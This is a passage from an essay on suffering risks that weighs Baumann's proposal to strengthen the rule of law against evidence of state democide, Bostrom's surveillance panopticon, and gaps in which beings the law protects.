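- Waiting would not sacrifice comparable benefits.

Peppiatt applies this to self-replicating probes, to independent colonies that can expand further, and to spacecraft that seed distant planets with microbes. Settlement within the solar system is different because people may be able to govern it more reliably.

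The second condition is easy to meet, since almost any large undertaking carries some chance of catastrophe. Peppiatt's argument therefore depends mostly on the other three. If a nightwatchman were shown to work, the third condition would no longer hold, so the argument is compatible with Taylor's proposal, which also accepts a delay while people settle on the design and the code. The fourth is the most open to dispute. Bostrom once argued that every second of delay wastes an enormous number of worthwhile future lives. Ćirković adds that if humans stay at home, another intelligent species may take the galaxy instead, and it might be crueller.

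The natural dangers of waiting are small. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid has a one in 100 million chance per year of causing human extinction, which comes to about one in 10,000 over ten thousand years. Settlements elsewhere in the solar system, which Peppiatt's argument leaves open, would reduce that risk further. Human-made dangers are harder to estimate and may be much larger.

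Waiting to launch interstellar probes also requires law enforcement. A ban would have to stop everyone capable of launching one, because a single self-replicating probe that escaped could found colonies beyond anyone's reach. But police would only have to guard the solar system, where news of a launch would arrive within hours.

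## Would stronger enforcement reduce the risk or increase it?

If one lapse in enforcement can have permanent results, stronger enforcement looks like the obvious remedy. *How can we reduce s-risks?* (Baumann, 2021) makes three such suggestions under the heading "Maintaining the rule of law".

### What Baumann proposes

Societies today ban extortion and enforce the ban, which Baumann thinks works fairly well. But the worst futures may involve advanced AI or space colonies, where the rule of law and much else that people now take for granted could break down. He therefore wants legal scholars to study how laws against threats and extortion could still hold in such settings, and how similar rules could apply to nations, multinational companies and kinds of actor that don't exist yet. Norms might help where law doesn't reach. For instance, a UN convention could outlaw using AI to make threats.

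Improving laws may matter less than enforcing them. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions anonymous hackers who have shut down cities' vital services to extort money. Extortion was already a crime in those cities, but a ban does little to deter people who expect to stay anonymous.

Baumann's second suggestion is to establish a coherent legal framework for space before large-scale settlement becomes feasible. He calls space "a free-for-all", which is a little strong, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states to claim territory there or put nuclear weapons in orbit. But its drafters were not planning for self-governing colonies around other stars.

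The third suggestion is to distribute future technology so that, ideally, no single actor can cause an s-risk. This doesn't depend on catching anyone, and it would guard against incidental s-risks as well as agential ones. But Baumann admits that "it is hard to see concrete ways" of doing it. Distribution also lowers the risk only if it means that a dangerous project needs the consent of, say, ten parties, so that each can block it. It raises the risk if each of the ten owns everything the project needs, because any one of them can then start it.

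People disagree about whether spreading power makes the world safer at all. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by Althaus and colleagues, a reader objected that imbalance of power is the real danger. The Mongols and the European colonisers killed on a huge scale because nobody could resist them. The reader added that even a benevolent power may change its values over time, so others must be able to keep it in check. One of the essay's authors replied that destructive wars are more likely between rivals of similar strength, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States dominated, were unusually peaceful. But that is one period of 25 years under one democracy, so it is weak evidence of what a dominant power would be like after a thousand years, the kind of timescale that matters for s-risks.

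Few of the relevant objections were written about Baumann's risk factor. The argument from state violence comes from research on genocide, and the argument about surveillance comes mostly from Bostrom's own paper and the replies to it. The doubts about probability apply to s-risks in general. Only the point about whom the law protects comes from Baumann.

### When the police do the killing

In many of the worst atrocities, the killers worked for the state. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel coined the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by governments. His web page *20th Century Democide* puts the twentieth-century total at 262 million, six times the number who died in combat.

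A third of that figure comes from two late revisions. Rummel raised his estimate for China's famine of 1958 to 1962 from zero to 38 million, after deciding that the government intended the deaths, and added 50 million for the colonies. Barbara Harff, a genocide scholar, complained in the 1990s that he nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She has since become more sympathetic, because perpetrators seldom keep honest records and nobody can produce indisputable global figures. Her own estimate for Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge started from sources giving 1.9 to 3 million dead, and she had to lower it after finding a demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

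Rummel counts rebels and warlords who control territory as governments, so some of the 262 million deaths in his total happened because a state had collapsed. Those deaths are evidence for Baumann's worry about weak enforcement, even though people cite the total against strong states.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a separate count of deaths from mass violence since 1800. It attributes 153 million deaths, or 60%, to totalitarian regimes, another 76 million, or 30%, to authoritarian ones, and less than 3% to democracies. That leaves somewhat under a tenth for killers outside any government. Althaus and his colleagues call the death tolls uncertain and many of their classifications debatable, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

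On the face of it, then, governments have been a far greater danger to people than the criminals they fail to catch. One reason is that until now only states have had the means to kill millions. According to the essay, this is likely to change, because someone who controls a sufficiently powerful AI could do enormous harm without controlling a state.

The essay also traces much of the killing to the people who captured the state. It attributes 174 million deaths to fanatics, meaning people with absolute certainty, hatred of an out-group and a willingness to use any violence. About 138 million of those deaths occurred under totalitarian regimes. Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their views long before they took power, and then built regimes to suit them. On this view, some state atrocities began as failures of enforcement. For example, a Munich court sentenced Hitler to five years in prison for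 the failed coup of 1923, but he was free before the end of 1924.

Police can both prevent atrocities and commit them. *The Role of State Sponsored Militias in Genocide* (Ahram, 2014) describes the usual recommendation of those who blame the state, which is to introduce democratic checks and balances and to shrink or restrain its coercive institutions. Shrinking these institutions would contradict Baumann's position, but restraining them would not, because the rule of law binds rulers as well as everyone else.

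Some evidence supports taming. Earlier studies of genocide found that a state's military strength did not consistently predict whether it would kill its own people. Colaresi and Carey (2008), in *To Kill or To Protect*, suggest that this is because armed forces can be used either to kill people or to protect them. They analysed state failures that led to genocide and found that the effect of larger security forces depended on whether institutions constrained the executive. *Rulers as Mass Murderers* separates limits on executive power from other features of democracy, such as elections, and similarly argues that rulers are less likely to target civilians where those limits are effective.

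Harff calls a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause" of mass killing. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989 and 1990, when military squads hunted down suspected rebels and between 13,000 and 30,000 people died. In research she cites, mass killing often follows an abrupt change of power or a serious armed challenge to the regime. Order is already failing at such times, so a strong state and a breakdown of security can occur together, and the worst case may be a ruler who has plenty of armed men but is losing control.

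Constraints on a government often don't protect people outside its borders. A critic commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. Western powers encouraged the massacres and provided intelligence support. A count of such killings by regime type would not show the part that democracies played.

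Constraints also need people to enforce them, such as judges who rule against the government and soldiers who refuse to fire. Obedient AI systems could replace the soldiers, and a world dictator could dismiss the judges. The rule of law is a good safeguard against the kinds of state abuse seen in the past, but it is hardest to maintain in the futures that Baumann worries about most.

### Surveillance and permanent tyranny

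Bostrom hypothesises that some future invention could devastate civilisation by default, so he considers far more intrusive policing than any state has today. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can demand an explanation or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

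He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to stamp out unpopular beliefs and ways of life. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology took hold there, the regime might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Domestic surveillance would also do little to prevent wars between states, and it might make them worse, since the bloodiest wars so far have relied on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

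A government could build the system and leave it on standby until an emergency required it. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests "structured transparency" to reduce the risk. Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for the task. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

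More surprisingly, Bostrom argues that building a surveillance system might make tyranny less likely. A dangerous invention might give only days of warning, and a frightened government would then seize whatever powers it could. A system built carefully in calm times might prevent that. This is plausible only if the system stays in careful hands, possibly for decades before any emergency. Bostrom gives no overall verdict. He presents his argument as one reason in favour of such powers, to be weighed against other reasons that he doesn't assess.

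Someone concerned with s-risks should be warier of universal surveillance than Bostrom is, because a permanent tyranny could be an s-risk, while the disasters he weighs against it would not be. Suppose, with invented figures, that surveillance cut the chance of a private group seizing permanent power and using it cruelly from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a reduction of 9 in 10,000. If it raised the chance of an equally cruel permanent government by more than that, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate either change nearly that precisely.

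Not every permanent tyranny would meet Baumann's definition. A dictatorship that stayed on Earth and left its subjects poor and bored would ruin humanity's prospects without causing astronomical suffering. A tyranny would cause suffering on that scale only if its rulers wanted it or were willing to cause it.

A state might also come to want extreme suffering as a legal punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. It counted those who agreed that if hell didn't exist we should create it, chose "forever" as the time evil people should spend in unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14% gave all three answers, as did 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The national samples were small, and giving these answers is very different from acting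 on them. Still, these respondents saw such suffering as justice. If there were digital minds that never died, a state that shared this view could carry out the punishment through its ordinary courts and prisons, and more effective enforcement would make more people suffer.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković worries that surveillance would create the people it is meant to catch. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who would destroy civilisation. More surveillance would then produce more of them, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

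Ćirković's main evidence is a novel, and even there the heroine's chief ally is an American billionaire who came to the same cause through radical environmentalism. The mechanism also fits people who want to end civilisation better than people who want to torment it, though a wish for revenge could lead to either. Ćirković presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can avoid the dangerous ones, and trying to deradicalise potential attackers. He grants that something like the Panopticon could prove necessary if we are unlucky.

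The economist Robin Hanson thinks Bostrom focused too much on the benefits of stronger governance. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson quotes a draft in which Bostrom planned to say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because they were already well known. Hanson replies that if we look for unfamiliar benefits of governance in the far future, we should look for unfamiliar harms there too. The published paper discusses the harms at greater length, but most of those it lists are familiar.

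Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had not yet seen any data series showing this, and he quotes Anders Sandberg, who had looked at the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. This bears on the second step of Baumann's argument, in which technology gives a bad actor the means to do vast harm. But Hanson was writing in 2018, before there were AI agents that could break into a government's computers. His broader warning is less dated. He cites the lawyers' saying that extreme cases make bad law, and argues that it is very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that calls for more government against one that calls for less.

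The physicist Michael Nielsen compares the Panopticon with Orwell's Big Brother, but he is more open to Bostrom's position than that comparison suggests. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he suspects there are other solutions but asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", meaning that it would suppress catastrophic risks while very strong guarantees protected people's liberties. Most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and have rarely shared the work with organisations that had different motives. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it means that nobody has tried the obvious safeguards.

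He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average East German, and has done him little harm. He concedes that Apple doesn't have the power of life and death over him. A system able to stop a catastrophe would need much of that power, so his comparison omits what would make the system dangerous. The nightwatchman proposal has the same problem.

### Whom the law protects

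Enforcement can only deter what the law prohibits. Baumann acknowledges this in a footnote, writing that deterring future malicious actors "also requires that the relevant laws pertain to all forms of suffering". No existing legal system comes close to meeting this condition.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year and calls it "arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time", but leaves these deaths out of its figures, partly for practical reasons. Including them would make societies with orderly courts and honest police look much worse.

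Strong enforcement can also protect the people who cause the suffering. When activists take hens from a legal farm, the police pursue the activists. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free US states to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and the more diligently officials enforced it, the fewer people escaped. If a company ran tormented digital minds on its own computers, someone who rescued them might count as a burglar under property law.

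The policing Bostrom proposes would not help these victims either. It is meant to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, and most people accept factory farming. The restriction makes sense as a safeguard against tyranny, but making a surveillance system safer for dissidents in this way also makes it less able to protect beings whom the majority ignores.

In his defence, Baumann never expected enforcement to be enough on its own. His 2019 list of risk factors covers indifference to animals and artificial minds under a separate factor. In his 2021 work, he lists widening moral concern to all sentient beings among his priorities, well before he discusses the rule of law. He warns that pushing too hard for this could provoke a backlash, perhaps a permanent one, and that severe conflict involving altruistic movements could itself lead to an s-risk.

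This defence works if the law can still change. A society might first extend legal protection to digital minds and then need police to enforce it. But if enforcement becomes very strong first, and the people in charge then make the legal code permanent, any gaps in it will be permanent too, as with the nightwatchman's code. The order therefore matters a good deal, and Baumann's three proposals don't specify it.

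### Too unlikely, or too hard to change?

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours takes s-risks seriously but ranks them below extinction. In *S-risks*, it guesses that futures worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. There may be strong incentives to prevent such futures, and few agents aim at suffering, much as DiGiovanni argues. But a civilisation that survives will probably settle space and gain the ability to do almost anything, including harm, and slavery and factory farming show that people will tolerate terrible suffering.

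80,000 Hours acknowledges that the guess is loose. It thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, so hardly anyone has checked it. Baumann's lower bound of one in a thousand is also compatible with "very unlikely". The real disagreement is over how much weight to give a small chance of enormous harm. Anyone who gives it great weight must also give great weight to the small chance that a stronger state becomes a permanent tyranny, so the low probability does not by itself favour more enforcement or less.

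It is also unclear whether people can do anything useful about sadistic actors. Research into how they might cause astronomical suffering could draw attention to ideas that would otherwise occur to almost no one. A measure that weakened sadists might also have side effects that outweigh the benefit. For example, a willingness to frustrate other people's aims out of spite often accompanies sadism, but it can also protect people from bullies, who may leave alone a victim known to hit back at any cost. A campaign to remove both traits could therefore make decent people easier to exploit.

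*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* answers doubts about tractability by recommending indirect work on proxies, conditions that reliably correlate with more future suffering, such as a lasting increase in sadism among the most powerful agents. This resolves part of the doubt, because we can recognize that powerful sadists are dangerous without predicting a particular catastrophe. But it doesn't show that any given measure against them will work without side effects.

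Police power is a worse proxy for suffering risk than sadism. Few people would argue that more sadism among powerful people would improve the future, but more police power may help or harm depending on who controls it and whom the law covers. Effective limits on rulers are a more promising goal than stronger policing. Colaresi and Carey's findings give some support for this, but their evidence is limited to human governments with human soldiers on Earth over a few decades.
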